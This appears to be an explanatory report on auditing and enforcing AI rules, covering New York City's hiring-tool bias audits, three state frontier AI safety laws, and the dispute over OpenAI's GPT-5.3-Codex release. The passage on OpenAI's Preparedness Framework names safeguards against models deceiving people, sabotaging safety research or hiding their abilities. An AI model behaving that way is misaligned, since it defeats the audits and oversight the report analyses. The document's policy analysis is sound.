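Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply, and the tool selects 400 of the men and 240 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

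Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

The auditor often depends on data from the tool's vendor, because most employers rent these tools. A vendor may pool the results of several employers, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that pooling can hide differences between jobs, and the city's own example appears to merge all the data. In this invented example, a vendor pools two jobs:

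| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 600 (50%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Office | 40 of 400 (10%) | 90 of 600 (15%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 370 of 1,000 (37%) | 0.92 |

Women do worse in each job, but the pooled ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8, because more women applied for the job that is easier to get. An auditor could calculate that ratio correctly from accurate records and still miss both problems.

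The city's rules also don't settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an audit firm, list the reliability of the data among the problems they met when they built software for these audits.

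### Employers decide whether the law covers them

A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, it does so when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If two employers rent the same software, one that ranks candidates mainly by the tool's score needs an audit, while one that gives the score slightly less weight than an interview doesn't. Coverage therefore depends on how managers use the score, which outsiders can't see.

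Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), tried to measure compliance from outside. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audit reports for 18 employers and notices to candidates for 13, and 11 had published both. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

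The researchers could not determine how many employers had broken the law. An employer with no published audit might use no tool, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might be hiding an audit it had paid for. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had published an audit. The share of covered employers that had published one could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used a covered tool, to 100%, if only those 14 did. The researchers call this "null compliance", because the public can't tell whether a missing record was required. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

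Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for audits and not published them. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking. Employers have a reason not to publish low ratios, which could help someone sue them for discrimination. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a lawsuit could cost much more.

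The city also keeps no central collection of the reports, so researchers have to assemble their own. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. Audits existed for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

### The Comptroller checks the city's work

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which the Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" after identifying at least 17 potential problems among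 the same 32 companies.

The Comptroller identified 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the city found one. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city missed about 94% of the violations it could have found. That figure is uncertain because the violations were only potential. Several could also belong to one company, so the number of companies in violation may be lower than 17. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality and posting of the audits, the auditors' independence, and the data and methods. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but its staff did not use the workbook or consult the office.

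The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Both counts could therefore include employers with bad audits, but not employers that used a covered tool and published nothing.

The department relied on complaints to find such employers. When the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. If real callers had the same experience, the department received only about a quarter of phone complaints.

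The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included routing complaints properly, reviewing audits more carefully and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The shortage of staff is a fair explanation for doing little, but the department's lack of evidence is a poor guide to compliance because most test complaints were misrouted.

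Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it.

The department has since gained staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases. In October 2026 the department proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. The new staff could search for unlisted hiring tools, for example by comparing vendors' customer lists with published audits.

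### Three state laws on frontier developers

The three state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as one regulatory template. The laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year.

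Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | The same, plus a summary and redacted version of each audit |
| What state officials receive | Risk assessments and incident reports | Risk assessments, incident reports and registration | Risk assessments, incident reports and audit results |
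| How often developers refresh the framework | At least a yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, developers can withhold sensitive details, such as trade secrets, from what they publish. California requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years, which would let an investigator compare the two versions. California also expects developers to summarize the risks from their internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. That is more frequent than the yearly federal inventories but still slow for models that change every few weeks.

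New York's registration began in November 2026, as WXXI News reported that October. Officials could use a register of large developers to check, for example, who had filed no framework. But it would have the same weakness as the hiring law if officials waited for companies to come forward, since each company calculates its own training compute.

California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but an investigator would have to find out what the developer's staff knew when they made the statement. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, far below the European Union's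 maximum.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under these laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that California also lets employees who report problems sue over retaliation, so employees may provide some evidence of false records.

### Who audits, and who checks the auditor

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with its own framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework must describe several things, including how the company protects unreleased weights and ensures its staff follow the framework. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says the law also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping the results.

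According to Carahsoft, a software reseller that summarised the law, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the report also goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These rules fix one fault of Local Law 144, because officials will have a copy of each report and can ask about a missing one. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a commercial interest in being hired again.

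California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, concerns the auditors themselves. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives its current title as "auditors: registration". According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version covered audits that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a summary from March 2026, describes rules against conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct. The final text may differ.

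SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so California's registry of auditors may at first have little to do with frontier developers. A registry can show who claims to be an auditor and whether anyone has complained about them, but not whether their audits are any good. New York City's experience suggests that somebody also has to redo a sample of the audits, as the Comptroller did.

### How a fast-growing firm can stay outside

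Revenue is a sensible measure in some ways because companies already keep financial records, which accountants often audit, and because the test exempts universities and small firms. The laws also count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. But this year's duties depend on last year's revenue, which may be out of date.

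A hypothetical developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It earns $10 million in January 2027, and its monthly revenue then grows 15% a month, or about fivefold a year.

| Date | What has happened | Is it a large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | It earns $47 million in the month, a rate of more than $500 million a year | No |
| 1 January 2028 | Its 2027 revenue was $290 million | No |
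| July 2028 | Its revenue for 2028 so far passes $500 million | No |
| 1 January 2029 | Its 2028 revenue was about $1.55 billion | Yes |
| 1 April 2029 | Illinois' audit duty begins, when it earns about $435 million a month | Yes |

The company therefore has no audit duty for about 16 months after its sales first reach an annual rate of $500 million, even if all its records are accurate. If the law instead used revenue over the most recent twelve months, the company would qualify at the end of April 2028, eight months earlier. Another remedy would be to count a developer as large if its training compute is far above the threshold, whatever it earns. This could cover a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing, which would never meet the revenue test however capable its models were.

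### The first dispute over a framework

Developers write their own frameworks, and if a framework is unclear, an audit of compliance with it will be too. The first public test came in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

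OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop models with a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing it.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. On that reading, the framework requires the safeguards only if a model has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability, but also that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

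The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The dispute involves two disagreements that need different evidence. The first is about what the framework required on the day of release, and the best evidence would be a dated copy of the text. OpenAI explained its reading in a separate document, so anyone who read only the framework would not have known about it. If the explanation amounted to a material change, SB 53 would have given OpenAI 30 days to publish the revised framework and a justification, and customers would already have been using the model by then. OpenAI says it only clarified what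 it had always meant.

The second disagreement, about whether the model had long-range autonomy, can't be settled by reading the framework. An auditor would need the test results, the expert group's notes and preferably access to the model. The complaint and the denial are public, but OpenAI holds the evidence that could decide between them. California's attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

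Illinois auditors will face similar questions. A developer could reduce its risk of failing an audit by writing vaguer promises, and an auditor who tests only compliance would have to pass it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed to the same weakness in SB 53, which he said asks companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it. Auditors could partly address this by reporting every passage they found too vague to test.

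### What an auditor could examine at each level

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each giving outside auditors more access than the one before and so allowing them to find out more. The table covers the first three.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions and settings of one system, through an API (a connection for other software), and a little non-public information about the system and decisions |
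| 2, moderate | At least months | Partial access to the model's internals, with all safeguards removable; samples of training and testing logs; records of how the company allocated its compute; full internal safety arguments; interviews with staff |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to the model's internals, wide continuous monitoring, and authority to look into any area of concern |

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a level 1 auditor could have run separate tests of the model's autonomy and compared the version OpenAI tested with the one it released. Outsiders could not make that comparison when two versions of Claude Mythos Preview shared a name. But the auditor would have seen little of how OpenAI reached its decision. A level 2 auditor could use interviews and internal documents to find out whether the expert group judged the model's autonomy before or after the release.

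Level 2 access would also help auditors check compute. It includes the kind of allocation records that outsiders lacked in the dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team. An auditor could use samples of training logs to check part of a developer's compute estimate, but not to find an undeclared run. That would require level 3 access, which gives the auditor authority to investigate any unexplained gap.

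Bias audits under Local Law 144 fall outside this scale because the auditor may work only from a table of past results, without ever using the tool. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system and training data. The audit can therefore report the table's contents accurately even though nobody has checked whether the table is complete.

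### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Some developers have promised more access than any state requires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

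Embedded evaluators could find problems sooner than yearly audits allow. METR and Redwood's reviewers arrived at OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack, but an evaluator already working there might have seen the warnings in May and June as they happened. Evaluators who stay for a long time may become reluctant to criticise the company, however, because they depend on it for access and see its staff every day.

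To judge whether the companies have kept these pledges, outsiders would need to know when the evaluators started, how many there are, what they can access and whether they can publish without permission. OpenAI left out comparable details in 2023 when it promised computing power for safety.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what Trump called "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". No court can enforce it, so a company could drop its auditor without being fined.

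The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state can accept compliance with federal laws, regulations or guidance documents in place of its own rules only if they impose requirements that are at least substantially equivalent. The accord is voluntary and imposes no requirements, so the five signatories that train frontier models should still expect to hire an auditor for 2028 if they meet the law's thresholds.
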